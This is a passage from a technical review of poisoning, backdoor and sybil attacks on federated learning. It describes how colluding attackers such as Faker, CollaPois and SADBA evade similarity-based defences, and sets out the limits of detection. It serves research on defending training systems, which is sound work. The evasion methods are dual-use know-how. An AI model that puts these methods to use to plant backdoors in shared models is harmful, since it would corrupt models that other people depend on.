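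FLAME and RoseAgg (a defence aimed specifically at colluders) kept the error under the new attack below 20% on all three datasets. But an older attack called FedPerturb raised FLAME's error on CIFAR-10 to 77%. The size of the threat is hard to judge from these results, because the only limit Zhao and colleagues state for the attackers is that they control fewer than half of the devices.

The defence FLAME shortens unusually long updates to the median length and keeps a cluster of more than half of the contributors, whose updates point in similar directions. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a backdoor attack designed to get past both steps. The attackers shorten the poisoned update, then turn it towards the average honest update until its angle to any honest update is no larger than the largest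 angle between two honest ones. If they can't see the honest updates, they train on their own clean data to get substitutes.

Yang and colleagues report that attacks of this kind broke FLAME and three other recent defences. An older, untargeted attack had failed completely against three of the four. One of the new attacks was on MDAM, which keeps the group of contributions with the smallest spread. The colluders all sent the same vector, so a server that also checked for excessive similarity would probably have caught them.

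Zhao and colleagues suggest that defenders adjust the boundary during training, because current attacks exploit a fixed boundary. They haven't tested this. A boundary that follows recent updates might also follow the attackers' updates, which are meant to move the centre.

### What a single number misses

A similarity score may leave colluders a lot of freedom even if it forces them to look similar to honest contributors. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?*, by Wang and colleagues (a different group from the designers of FLARE), presents an attack called Faker. The attacker trains an honest model, then multiplies each weight by a positive factor, choosing the factors to change the model as much as possible while its score still passes.

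Suppose the server checks only a model's length. An honest model with the weights $(3,4)$ has length 5. An attacker can multiply the first weight by 4/3 and the second by 3/4 to get $(4,3)$, which also has length 5. With a million weights, the attacker has far more combinations to choose from. But Wang and colleagues used only two factors, one for a single layer and one for the rest of the model, because using more took longer and hardly increased the damage.

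They ran Faker with 100 contributors, 20 of them attackers, and gave each contributor data from five of the ten classes. The attack passed all the main defences they tested in every round. The table shows the error on Fashion-MNIST, and the last column shows the effect of their proposed remedy.

| Defence | No attack | Faker | Faker, with a random half of the weights compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 40% | 90% | 40% |
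| FLTrust | 17% | 60% | 18% |
| FLAME | 18% | 90% | 19% |
| FoolsGold | 18% | 49% | Not tested |

The version of Faker used against FoolsGold was a sybil attack. Under the same conditions, Fung and colleagues' original label-flipping sybils had no effect.

In the main tests, the attackers didn't communicate. When Wang and colleagues let them share their models, the error rose by at most 8 percentage points, and often not at all. Attackers working separately can therefore do nearly as much harm as a coordinated group, and a search for collusion may miss them because they aren't colluding. Faker worked with a single attacker against only one of the six defences, ShieldFL, where one attacker among 100 pushed the error to 90% on all three datasets. Against the other five, a lone attacker raised the error by at most 10 points, though Wang and colleagues stress that Faker works with a single attacker.

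Their remedy is for the server to compare only a random subset of the weights, chosen after all the contributions have arrived. Fung and colleagues had suggested something similar for FoolsGold, reasoning that attackers can't plan for a comparison they can't predict. When the server compared a random half of the weights, the error in most set-ups returned almost to its level without an attack, even when half the contributors were attackers.

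This result is surprisingly good. In a large model, a random half of the weights should be representative, so after rescaling, its cosine or length should differ from the whole model's by much less than 1%, unless a few weights dominate. An attacker who passes the full comparison with a little room to spare should usually pass the random one too. The results also match those of a defence that tests each model on clean data, to two decimal places in all 54 comparisons, possibly because both defences removed every attacker. The attackers in these tests had prepared for the ordinary comparison, so the remedy still needs a test against attackers who expect it.

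### Dividing the backdoor

In the label-flipping and backdoor attacks that FoolsGold stopped, each sybil trained on the whole attack. In a distributed backdoor attack, colluders instead split the trigger into parts, such as four small blocks of pixels, and each trains on images with just one block. The finished model responds when all four blocks appear together. The colluders' data differ more than if they all used the full trigger, so their updates may differ more too.

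A later version uses combinations of blocks to make the backdoor last longer. It needs one colluder for each combination, excluding those with no blocks or all of them, so $m$ blocks require $2^m-2$ colluders. Four blocks require 14 colluders, and nine require 510, which is more than a system with 100 contributors can have. *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by spreading the combinations evenly over however many colluders there are. It also picks the best position for the trigger in each image. The colluders tell each other how well they have learned the backdoor, so that the slower ones can train harder.

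On Fashion-MNIST with four blocks, Feng and colleagues report that their backdoor still worked 49% of the time 50 rounds after the colluders planted it, compared with 31% for the earlier version. Each colluder attacked in only one round, so FoolsGold would have no series of poisoned updates to add up.

The evidence that the attack evades detection is much weaker. Feng and colleagues state that current defences are ineffective against it, but they report no results for any defence, and one of the two works they cite there is an attack on object detectors. A server might be able to detect the attack in two ways. Every part of the trigger teaches the model the same wrong label, which should pull the colluders' output layers in a common direction, and the output layer is the one FoolsGold checks. The colluders also scale up their updates to outweigh everyone else's, which a check on update length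 might catch. They can avoid this by training with an added penalty for looking unusual, but this weakens the backdoor somewhat.

Lian and colleagues found in their experiments that splitting the trigger doesn't reliably make a backdoor stronger. Its main benefit to colluders may be disguise, which the experiments didn't measure.

### Using honest diversity

Differences between honest contributors' data help FoolsGold, but they can also make colluders more powerful. Honest updates that point in many directions partly cancel out, so a small group whose updates always point the same way can steer the model.

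CollaPois, an attack by Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, makes use of this. The colluders pool their data and train one backdoored model $X$ in advance. Whenever the server picks a colluder, it sends

$$\psi\,(X-w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the current shared model and $\psi$ is a random number, for example between 0.9 and 1. Every colluder thus pulls the shared model towards $X$. They don't need to train during the attack or know anything about the honest updates.

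Lai and colleagues estimate how many colluders this takes if all the honest updates push against the attack. Let $\beta$ be the angle between an honest update and the exact opposite of the attack, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in radians, and let $\psi$ lie between $a$ and $b$. The colluders' share of all contributors must then be at least

$$\frac{2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}{a+b+2-\sigma^2-\mu^2}.$$

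With $\psi$ between 0.9 and 1 and $\sigma=0.1$, the formula gives a required share of 22% for an average angle of 1.2 radians (69 degrees), but only 1.6% for 1.4 radians (80 degrees). Much of this drop comes from replacing $\cos\beta$ with $1-\beta^2/2$ in the derivation, an approximation that is inaccurate near a right angle. At 1.4 radians the cosine is 0.17, but the approximation gives 0.02. With the true cosine, the required shares are about 28% and 15%, so diversity still helps the colluders, but much less than the formula implies.

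Lai and colleagues used 5,600 contributors for classifying the sentiment of short texts and 3,400 for recognising handwriting, and made 1% of them colluders. The average attack success rate was modestly higher with the most varied data (83.3%) than with nearly uniform data (79.9%). Two of the four defences in the main tests limit the length of updates and add noise, and attack success rates against them reached 89.0% and 91.6%. The other two, Krum and a defence that adjusts the learning rate, weakened the backdoor but lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 25% and 62%, respectively.

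None of these four defences makes the obvious check for contributors whose updates are too alike. Colluders picked in the same round all send positive multiples of the same vector, so the cosine similarity between their updates is exactly 1. The random factor $\psi$ changes only the length of each update, although Lai and colleagues suggest that it helps to vary the angles. Their statistical tests found no significant difference between malicious and honest updates, but they did not compare colluders with each other.

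Even so, a server that compares only the current round's updates would rarely have two colluders to compare. In the sentiment experiment, each of the 56 colluders had a 1% chance of taking part in a given round, so there were 0.56 colluders per round on average, and two or more in only about 11% of rounds. The server would have to keep past updates and compare contributors across rounds, as FoolsGold can, and account for changes in $X-w_t$ as the shared model moves.

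The attack harmed some honest contributors much more than others. Many contributors in these experiments ended up with a version of the model adapted to their own data, so the backdoor could be strong in one version and weak in another. For the handwriting experiment, Lai and colleagues ranked the honest contributors into groups by how well the backdoor worked on them and how accurate their models otherwise were, then measured how closely each group's mix of labels matched the colluders' pooled data.

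| Honest contributors | Similarity of labels to the colluders' data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 98.5% |
| Rest of the top 25% | 0.91 | 67.1% |
| Rest of the top 50% | 0.90 | 58.2% |
| Bottom 50% | 0.85 | 31.6% |

The attack success rate falls down the table partly because it was used in the ranking. The similarity of labels also falls, which is more informative. Contributors whose data resemble the colluders' are the most exposed, and Lai and colleagues explain that these contributors' honest updates point closer to the direction of the attack. A similarity check may also be most likely to flag these contributors by mistake. An average over all contributors can hide the damage. With only 0.5% colluders, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time on 15% of honest contributors, even under defences.

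### What counts as an adaptive attacker?

Designers who say their defence withstands adaptive attackers can mean different things. *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) notes that the field has no generally accepted definition, which makes defences hard to compare.

The usual definition comes from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who introduced the penalty for looking unusual that SADBA also uses. The attacker minimises

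$$\alpha L_{\text{ano}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{class}},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ measures how badly the model does on its ordinary task and the backdoor, and $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual it looks to the defence. The attacker has to find a good value of $\alpha$ by trial and error. If $\alpha$ is too low, the defence catches the attack, and if it is too high, the backdoor doesn't work. A defence may therefore pass such a test only because the testers chose a poor value.

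The 2024 paper's method, AutoAdapt, replaces the single penalty with a range of acceptable values for each quantity that the defence checks. An optimisation algorithm searches for an effective attack that stays within all the ranges. This removed the manual search and made tests 15 times faster. It also helps attackers against defences that combine several checks, because an attacker who evades one check may otherwise fail another, as the noisy sybils did when the server checked the size of their updates.

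The attacker's knowledge also matters. Yang and colleagues separate knowledge of the defence from knowledge of the honest updates. When a defence is public, the most realistic attacker knows the defence but can't see the honest updates, though colluders with clean data of their own can estimate them. By this standard, Fung and colleagues' tests of FoolsGold were adaptive, since their sybils computed the same similarities that the server would use. The test of Faker against randomly chosen weights was not adaptive, because Faker stayed the same when the defence changed.

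There is little evidence from independent attacks on the newest defences. The most recent defence in Zhao and colleagues' comparison dates from 2024, and the four in Lai and colleagues' main tests are older. Designers' own tests can also be less demanding than they look. Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare models' outputs on clean test images, and their tests included attackers who kept their updates close to the previous honest average. That tactic is tailored to a server that compares weights, but it does not disguise a model's outputs. Colluders who knew this defence would train their models to respond to ordinary images as honest models do, and would change only the responses to images with the trigger.

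## How much can similarity reveal even in principle?

A similarity check can weaken colluders even if it never identifies them. They must make their updates less alike to pass it, which shrinks their combined effect if the server also limits the length of each update. How much it shrinks depends on how strict the check can be without rejecting honest contributors.

### What dissimilarity costs colluders

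Suppose the server accepts only updates of length $B$ or less, and rejects any two whose cosine similarity is above $c$, where $c$ is at least 0. If $m$ colluders send the updates $u_1,\dots,u_m$, the squared length of their sum is

$$\Big\lVert\sum_i u_i\Big\rVert^2=\sum_i\lVert u_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i\neq j}\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert\cos(u_i,u_j)\;\le\; mB^2+m(m-1)\,cB^2.$$

The colluders' combined push on the model is therefore at most

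$$B\sqrt{m\,(1+(m-1)c)}.$$

This limit comes from a direct calculation, not a published result. Colluders can reach it by sending updates of length $B$, spaced evenly around the direction they want so that every pair has a cosine of exactly $c$.

| Highest cosine allowed | Push of 10 colluders | Push of 100 colluders | Colluders needed for a push of $10B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no check) | $10B$ | $100B$ | 10 |
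| 0.8 | $9.1B$ | $89.6B$ | 12 |
| 0.3 | $6.1B$ | $55.4B$ | 18 |
| 0 | $3.2B$ | $10B$ | 100 |

A similarity limit of 0.8, the threshold that Wan and colleagues chose, reduces the combined push of ten colluders by only 9%. With a limit of $c$, each colluder keeps at least $\sqrt c$ of its push however many colluders there are, so a limit of 0.3 leaves each with at least 55%. Only a limit of 0 makes extra identities much less useful, and even then four times as many identities push twice as hard.

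That may be enough for a targeted attack. In the MNIST experiment with the digit 1, two sybils outweighed the only honest contributor with images of 1s by two to one. By this arithmetic, four sybils whose updates are at right angles to one another could outweigh that contributor by the same ratio.

The limit on length is essential because, without it, ten colluders whose updates are at right angles can make them 3.2 times as long and recover the full $10B$. The lack of a limit is also why cancelling noise works so well against cosine similarity alone. Fung and colleagues leave the limit to other defences because FoolsGold compares only directions.

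The calculation also covers only the weights the server compares, so colluders can submit identical changes to all the other weights. It does not cover colluders who take part in different rounds unless the server keeps their past updates.

### How many identities can one attacker have?

Since more identities always help an attacker, it matters how many the attacker can create. Douceur studied this for a network without a central authority, where participants must either test newcomers themselves or rely on others they have already accepted. He argues that two parties can directly show they are distinct only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone. For example, a participant could ask all newcomers to solve a hard puzzle at the same time.

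Douceur proved four limits on such tests:

- An attacker with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as $\rho$ participants.
- If newcomers take the test at different times, one attacker can pass as any number of them by reusing the same resources.
- If newcomers can get in with $q$ existing members vouching for them, $q$ attackers can bring in unlimited false identities.
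- If honest participants don't coordinate when they test newcomers, even an attacker with minimal resources can gain one identity for every $q$ honest participants. With 1,000 honest participants and ten vouchers required, that makes 100 identities.

With almost no effort, a single attacker can send two dissimilar updates by adding noise to each that cancels when the updates are aggregated. Low cosine similarity is therefore no evidence that two contributors are independent.

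Douceur's result assumes that no central authority vouches for identities. A federated learning server can fill that role if it knows its contributors, as in a consortium of banks. Training through an app that anyone can install is closer to Douceur's setting.

### How similar are honest contributors?

To avoid rejecting anyone honest, the server has to set $c$ above the highest cosine between any two honest contributors. A single pair of honest hospitals with similar patients can therefore determine how similar colluders can be and still pass the check.

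The threshold of 0.8 rests on Wan and colleagues' claim that honest updates are never extremely similar. *Shielding Federated Learning* (2022), one of the papers they cite for this, reports that the highest cosine similarity between honest updates fell sharply towards 0 after several rounds, even though all contributors had IID data. It attributes this to gradients shrinking towards zero as the model converges. But cosine similarity doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so a more likely reason is that the part that honest gradients share shrinks while their random differences remain.

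In federated averaging, contributors take many training steps before sending an update. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) found that honest contributors' updates pointed in almost identical directions under this method when the data were IID. When honest contributors sent an update after every step, the cosines between their updates varied widely and many were negative, whether or not the data were IID.

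The number of training steps can explain the difference, because random noise cancels over many steps just as it does in FoolsGold's update histories. With noise three times as long as the shared direction, as in that example, two honest updates would reach a cosine of 0.8 after 36 steps. The claim that honest updates are never extremely similar is therefore not true in general. Where it fails, a threshold of 0.8 could reject most honest contributors. (Copies of one AI model working as agents may be more alike still.)

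FoolsGold also depends on honest contributors being different enough from one another. Fung and colleagues' proof that it doesn't hinder training assumes that honest contributors' updates tend towards directions with a cosine of at most 0.38, at the standard setting $\kappa=1$. It also assumes that all sybils tend towards the same direction, so that their cosine rises above 0.62. Sybils who stay below 0.38 satisfy the condition for honest contributors. Ten of them could together push with up to $6.6B$, about two thirds of what they could without FoolsGold.

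In practice, FoolsGold sometimes penalised honest contributors even when their data had no classes in common. This happened on the network traffic data and in a backdoor attack on MNIST, where a single attacker labelled images containing the trigger as 7s. The attack failed, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model recognised few real 7s. FoolsGold had probably penalised the honest contributor with images of 7s because their updates resembled the attacker's.

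Chance similarity helps explain why honest contributors also looked like colluders when FoolsGold compared too few weights. The MNIST model has 7,840 weights. The typical chance cosine is about 0.01 if the server compares all of them, 0.11 if it compares 1%, and 0.35 if it compares eight. The last figure is close to the 0.38 that the proof allows, even before counting similarity from the shared task.

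FoolsGold succeeded in the 25 tests with overlapping data, but Fung and colleagues report those results as attack success rates, which don't measure how much influence honest contributors lost. The tests are good evidence that overlapping data alone doesn't let sybils through, but weak evidence that honest contributors with overlapping data are safe from false accusations.

### Most of the accused may be honest

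Even a check that is usually right can accuse mostly honest contributors if colluders are rare. Suppose there are 10 colluders among 1,000 contributors, and the server flags 95% of colluders and 5% of honest contributors. It flags 9.5 colluders and 49.5 honest contributors on average, so the share of flagged contributors who are colluders is

$$\frac{0.95\times10}{0.95\times10+0.05\times990}=\frac{9.5}{59}\approx16\%.$$

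| Honest contributors flagged | Share of flagged contributors who are colluders |
|---|---|
| 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

It is hard to keep false alarms rare when one close match is enough for an accusation. In this example, each honest contributor is compared with 989 other honest contributors. If one honest pair in 10,000 exceeds the similarity threshold, and matches are independent, about 9% of honest contributors will have at least one match.

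Checking repeatedly helps if the errors are independent between rounds. If the server accuses only contributors it flags in all three of three rounds, it then accuses 8.6 colluders and 0.1 honest contributors on average. But a contributor with unusual data has that data in every round. If the server flags 20 honest contributors every time for this reason, the share of colluders among the accused falls from 99% to 30%, and further rounds won't raise it.

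The harm from wrongly flagging a contributor also depends on how the server responds. Leaving out a random 5% of honest updates for one round does little harm to the model. Publicly accusing 50 innocent organisations, or always excluding the same 20 contributors, is a much more serious error.

### Contributors with rare data

Defences that exclude outliers can lose rare data even when nobody is attacking. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier with 20 honest contributors. Each digit had only a fraction as many examples as the digit before it. In the non-IID version, contributors also had different digits.

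| Rule | Accuracy, IID | Accuracy, non-IID | Accuracy, non-IID with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Median of each weight | 97.7% | 80.4% | 95.6% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 97.3% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models reached an accuracy of 80 or 90%, but Karimireddy and colleagues explain that they learned only the two or three most common digits. This can happen because the median can ignore almost half the contributors, even when all are honest. If 50 contributors submit an update of −1 for a weight and 51 submit +1, the average is close to 0, but the median is +1.

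Bucketing sorts contributors into small random groups, here pairs, and applies the rule to the groups' averages. This makes the inputs more alike, but one attacker can spoil a whole group, so the share of bad inputs can double. *Fixing by Mixing* adds that random grouping isn't guaranteed to reduce the differences between inputs in any given round, and that attackers can do the most damage in the rounds when it doesn't. Centred clipping shortens updates that are far from an estimate of the average. It excludes nobody, which may be why it lost no accuracy here, but someone has to choose the distance beyond which updates are shortened.

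*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) studied attacks that use rare data. The attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains aeroplanes, but none in Southwest's colours. In one test, ten honest contributors also had Southwest photographs, correctly labelled. Krum never selected an update from the attacker or from any of the ten. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted one from the honest ten, but only in rounds where several of them took part.

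Honest contributors with rare data could fail either a search for outliers or a search for excessive similarity. If only one of two hospitals that treat the same rare disease takes part in a round, its update may look like an outlier. If both take part, their updates may pass the search for outliers, but their similarity could make the hospitals look like colluders.

In another test, 90 contributors had similar data, but one of them also had 588 correctly labelled photographs of planes from another airline, WOW. Krum kept out the backdoor, but it also rejected this contributor as too different, and the model did badly on the WOW planes. Without a defence, the model performed more evenly across contributors but learned the backdoor.

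Excluding honest contributors with rare data can also help an attacker who gets through. Wang and colleagues found that the backdoor became weaker when honest contributors held more of the correctly labelled Southwest photographs, because their training partly erased it. Krum strengthened the attack when the attacker kept its model close to the shared one, because Krum could accept the attacker's update and ignore the honest ones.

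Clean test data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Fung and colleagues tried a defence called RONI, which rejects an update if it makes the model less accurate on the server's test set. In their MNIST set-up, each honest contributor had images of only one digit. All five sybils got negative scores in every round, but so did every honest contributor except the one with images of 1s. Training on one digit makes the model worse at the others, and RONI can't distinguish this from an attack.

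*FedPCA* (2025) describes the same conflict for contributors with wrong labels. The model makes larger errors on both mislabeled and rare data than on common data, so giving more weight to contributors with large errors helps both kinds, and giving them less weight suppresses both. The conflict was still unresolved in September 2026. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that detection of rare attack types collapsed when the server took the median of each model weight, and called for methods that can tell rare data from adversarial outliers. It tested only one dataset, spread evenly among contributors, and predicts that uneven data would make the problem worse.

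*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) argues that defences against attackers are "not neutral". Someone has to decide how much rare data to risk losing in exchange for security.

### When the updates are exactly the same

No method of combining updates can always exclude colluders while still learning from honest contributors with unusual data. Suppose a model has one weight, 90 contributors have data for which the best value is 0, and ten have data for which it is 10. If all are honest, and the ten are, for example, clinics that treat the same rare disease, the best compromise is the average, 1. If the ten are colluders who made up their data, the right answer is 0. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so comparing them can't distinguish the two. It must therefore choose the same value in both, and that value will be at least 0.5 off in one of them.

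Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version. Let $\delta$ be the largest possible share of attackers, and let $\zeta^2$ be the largest average squared difference between an honest contributor's gradient and the honest average. For any training method, there are cases in which the squared gradient of the true objective at the final model is at least a constant times

$$\delta\,\zeta^2.$$

In the example, $\delta=0.1$ and $\zeta^2=9$, and the squared error of $0.5^2=0.25$ is $\delta\zeta^2$ divided by 3.6. More training doesn't help, and the limit applies even to simple problems with a single best solution. It assumes that the server has only the contributors' answers. If the server could check the ten clinics' records or had its own examples of the disease, the two cases would no longer look the same. The result describes the worst case, so a particular group of colluders may be easy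 to spot.

The limit disappears if there is no attacker ($\delta=0$) or if honest contributors agree completely ($\zeta=0$). Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can also reach the best solution if the model is large enough to fit everyone's data, provided that honest disagreement shrinks fast enough compared with the average gradient and the share of attackers is small enough. In such a model, all honest gradients shrink to zero as training approaches the best solution, so an attacker whose updates don't shrink stands out.

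This wouldn't help if honest contributors labeled the same input differently, because no model could fit all their labels. The proof also covers only overall error, so it doesn't rule out a backdoor. A large model can learn a backdoor as well as rare data. Wang and colleagues found that wider networks were easier to backdoor, but that smaller ones were less accurate on their ordinary task.

Attackers can also exploit the differences between honest contributors by copying one of them. In Karimireddy and colleagues' "mimic" attack, all the attackers send the same update as a chosen honest contributor, which makes that contributor's data seem more common than it is. When five of the 25 contributors were attackers and the data was non-IID, accuracy was 37% with Krum and 64% with the median of each weight, compared with 93% with plain averaging.

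If five colluders copied an honest contributor's update, a server that checks for excessive similarity would detect six identical updates but couldn't tell who had copied whom. FoolsGold would suppress all six, and its pardoning step wouldn't help, because the honest contributor's highest similarity is the same as the colluders'. The colluders could use this to suppress a competitor's updates. They would have to see the competitor's update before sending their own, which Karimireddy and colleagues allow but Fung and colleagues assume is impossible.

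Experiments also show that it is hard to tell differences caused by attackers from those caused by honest contributors' data. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate attackers' effect from how much the lengths of honest contributors' models differed during training. These differences generally grew with the share of attackers, but they also changed with the contributors' data, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the two causes can't be completely separated. More uneven data didn't always make the differences larger. On Fashion-MNIST, they were larger with moderately uneven data than with the most uneven data tested. The measurements also used only contributors known to be honest, and a real server wouldn't know which contributors those are.

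Later theory has mostly made the limit more precise. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) also constructs two problems that look the same after the server has combined the updates. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) allows disagreement among honest contributors to grow with the gradient, and shows that the known guarantees for a common family of methods can't be improved. Both papers assume the worst combining rule that still meets a given standard of robustness, so a particular rule may do better. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) also requires protecting each contributor's privacy. Its limit doesn't improve when contributors have more examples, because in the worst case all of a contributor's examples are copies of a single example.

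### Can a server prove that a model has no backdoor?

A server might search each model for a backdoor instead of comparing contributors. Wang and colleagues give three theoretical reasons this is difficult.

The first concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues prove that if such changes exist for a set of inputs, then a change to the weights of one layer can make the model give the same wrong answers on the original inputs, while its answers on the training data stay the same. The change to the weights is no larger than

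$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho},$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the changes to the inputs, $k$ is the number of backdoor inputs, and $\rho$ measures how distinct the layer's responses to different inputs are. If small changes to the inputs are enough, an update that carries the backdoor may be small too, and so hard to notice by its length.

The proof assumes a fully connected network with ReLU activations and limits on the size of its weights. The layer's responses to all the training and backdoor inputs must also be linearly independent, so the layer needs at least as many neurons as there are inputs. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with the backdoor inputs added, the layer would need more than 50,000 neurons. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that an attacker can give the shared model those weights when the server averages the attacker's updates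 with those of honest contributors.

The second result is that checking a network for backdoors is NP-hard, so no efficient method can work in every case unless P = NP. Wang and colleagues show how to turn any 3-SAT problem, a standard type of logic puzzle, into a network that gives a wrong answer only if the puzzle has a solution. A reliable check for backdoors would therefore solve every such puzzle. The result holds even if the server knows the correct answer for every possible input, which no real server does. But it applies only to methods that must be certain about every input and every network, so a method that finds most real backdoors remains possible.

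The third result is that a backdoor can occupy such a small part of the input space that a search is very unlikely to find it. For example, a network could misbehave only when an image's average pixel brightness exceeds 75% of the maximum. If every pixel is random and independent, fewer than one in $10^{42}$ MNIST-sized images would be that bright. (The proof sketch sets the threshold at 50%, which half of all images would exceed, but a higher threshold makes the argument work.) Following the model's gradients doesn't help if its output is constant on all other inputs. However, real images aren't random pixels, and a server that guessed what kind of trigger to look for could search far fewer inputs.

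These results apply to searching a single model for unknown bad behaviour. Checking whether several contributors sent similar updates is computationally easy and doesn't require knowing the trigger. However, there is no guarantee that colluders' updates will be similar, or that honest contributors' updates won't be.

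## Can these checks run in real training systems?

Most similarity checks need access to each contributor's individual update. Some federated systems prevent this because updates can leak private data. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues give an example from language models, whose first layer has a row of weights for each word in the vocabulary. Training on a message changes only the rows for the words in it, so the update reveals which words the message contained.

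### Masks that cancel out

With secure aggregation, the server learns the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Byrd, Mugunthan and colleagues (2022), in *Collusion Resistant Federated Learning with Oblivious Distributed Differential Privacy*, describe a basic version. For each weight, every pair of contributors $i$ and $j$ agrees on a secret random number $r_{ij}$. One of them adds it and the other subtracts it, so contributor $i$ sends

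$$y_i=w_i+\sum_{j>i}r_{ij}-\sum_{k<i}r_{ki}\pmod p.$$

Suppose three contributors hold the values 1, 2 and 6, the secret numbers are $r_{12}=50$, $r_{13}=20$ and $r_{23}=70$, and $p$ is 100. They send 71, 22 and 16. The server adds these to get 109, which is 9 modulo 100, the correct total.

Under secure aggregation, two colluders with identical updates would send unrelated numbers, so the server can't see that the updates match. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation disables every defence that inspects individual updates. The server can still test the combined model and reject a whole round, as BaFFLe does, but it can't tell who caused the problem.

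Byrd and colleagues use "collusion" for a different threat, in which contributors work together to expose another contributor's data. If all contributors but one subtract their own updates from the total, they are left with the remaining contributor's update. To prevent this, each contributor receives two encrypted noise terms from every other contributor and adds one of each pair to its update. The others don't know which terms it chose, so they can't subtract the noise exactly.

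### Comparing updates without reading them

Encryption can let servers compute a similarity score without seeing the updates. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) divides the work between two servers. One holds the masked update $g+r$ and an encrypted copy of the mask $r$, and the other holds the decryption key. Together they compute the length of $g$ and its cosine similarity to a reference update. The first server must operate on encrypted numbers for every entry of the update, so compressing updates beforehand saves a lot of computation.

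A search for colluders has to compare contributors with each other. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes how two servers can compare a pair of encrypted updates. With 100 contributors, checking every pair takes 4,950 comparisons, while checking each contributor against a single reference takes 100. In both schemes, privacy depends on the two servers not pooling their information.

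Compression also makes the scores less accurate. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) shrinks each model to a few dimensions and proves that, with high probability, a true cosine of $c$ becomes at least $(c-\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a pair with a true cosine of 0.8 could score as low as 0.64, so the check could miss a pair it would have flagged without compression.

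Trusted hardware removes the need to calculate with encrypted numbers. The server could compare the updates inside a protected area of a processor, like those that CrowdGuard uses, and release only the result. Contributors then have to trust the processor's design instead of the server's owner.

The server could also divide the contributors into groups, apply secure aggregation within each group and compare the totals, but this dilutes the evidence of collusion. Suppose each group of ten contains one colluder, all the colluders send the same update, and all other updates are at right angles to it and to each other. The cosine between two group totals is then only 0.1. Summing also amplifies whatever honest updates have in common. If the cosine between any two honest updates is 0.1, the cosine between the totals of two entirely honest groups of ten is 0.53. Smaller groups reduce the dilution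 but give contributors less privacy.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues suggest hiding who sent each update rather than its content. A contributor passes its update to another contributor, who may submit it or refuse. If they refuse, the sender tries someone else. The server can then compare all the updates in a round, but it can't build a history for each contributor or exclude an attacker from later rounds.

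### When few contributors take part in each round

The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of contributors. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* measured this growth for FoolsGold on a small image network, and the largest runs used all the available memory. Storing update histories is probably a bigger obstacle than computing time. For a model with a million weights, a modern graphics processor can compare all 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 phones in seconds, but storing a history for each of ten million phones would take about 40 terabytes.

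Most of those histories would also be too short to help. In the earlier example of sybils whose updates are mostly noise, the cosine between two histories reaches 0.8 after 36 contributions. If 1% of contributors take part in each round, a sybil needs about 3,600 rounds to contribute 36 times.

Blanco-Justicia and colleagues ran an experiment with this level of participation, spreading MNIST evenly over 1,000 contributors and picking ten at random in each round. The attackers trained the model to label 4s as 7s and scaled up their updates. A single attacker had little effect, and only for a few rounds after being picked. They then tested coalitions of 10% to 40% of all contributors. The table shows how many colluders to expect in a round, by direct calculation.

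| Coalition's share of contributors | Average number of colluders in a round | Rounds with at least two | Rounds with a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 26% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | 2 | 63% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 3 | 85% | 5% |
| 40% | 4 | 95% | 17% |

A server that compares only the current round's updates would usually find no pair of colluders from a 10% coalition, because the round would include at most one member. A 40% coalition would be the majority in one round out of six, which violates the assumption in many defences that most participants are honest.

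Without a defence, all these coalitions succeeded. Against a 20% coalition, the median, Krum and a check of each update on the server's test data all worked well, but discarding updates far from the average did not. Against a 40% coalition, the median failed too. Krum gave the best results, even though its guarantee covers at most three attackers among ten contributors and a 40% coalition has four or more in about 60% of rounds. The set-up probably helped Krum, because honest contributors had similar data and the attackers doubled their updates, which also doubled the distances between them. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues didn't test FoolsGold or any other search for excessive similarity.

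### How many attackers are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider coalitions of this size unrealistic for services that train models across many phones. They point out that research on defences assumes up to 50% of contributors are compromised, while they tested at most 1%. They argue that anyone able to break into so many devices could make more money by stealing passwords, committing advertising fraud or demanding ransoms.

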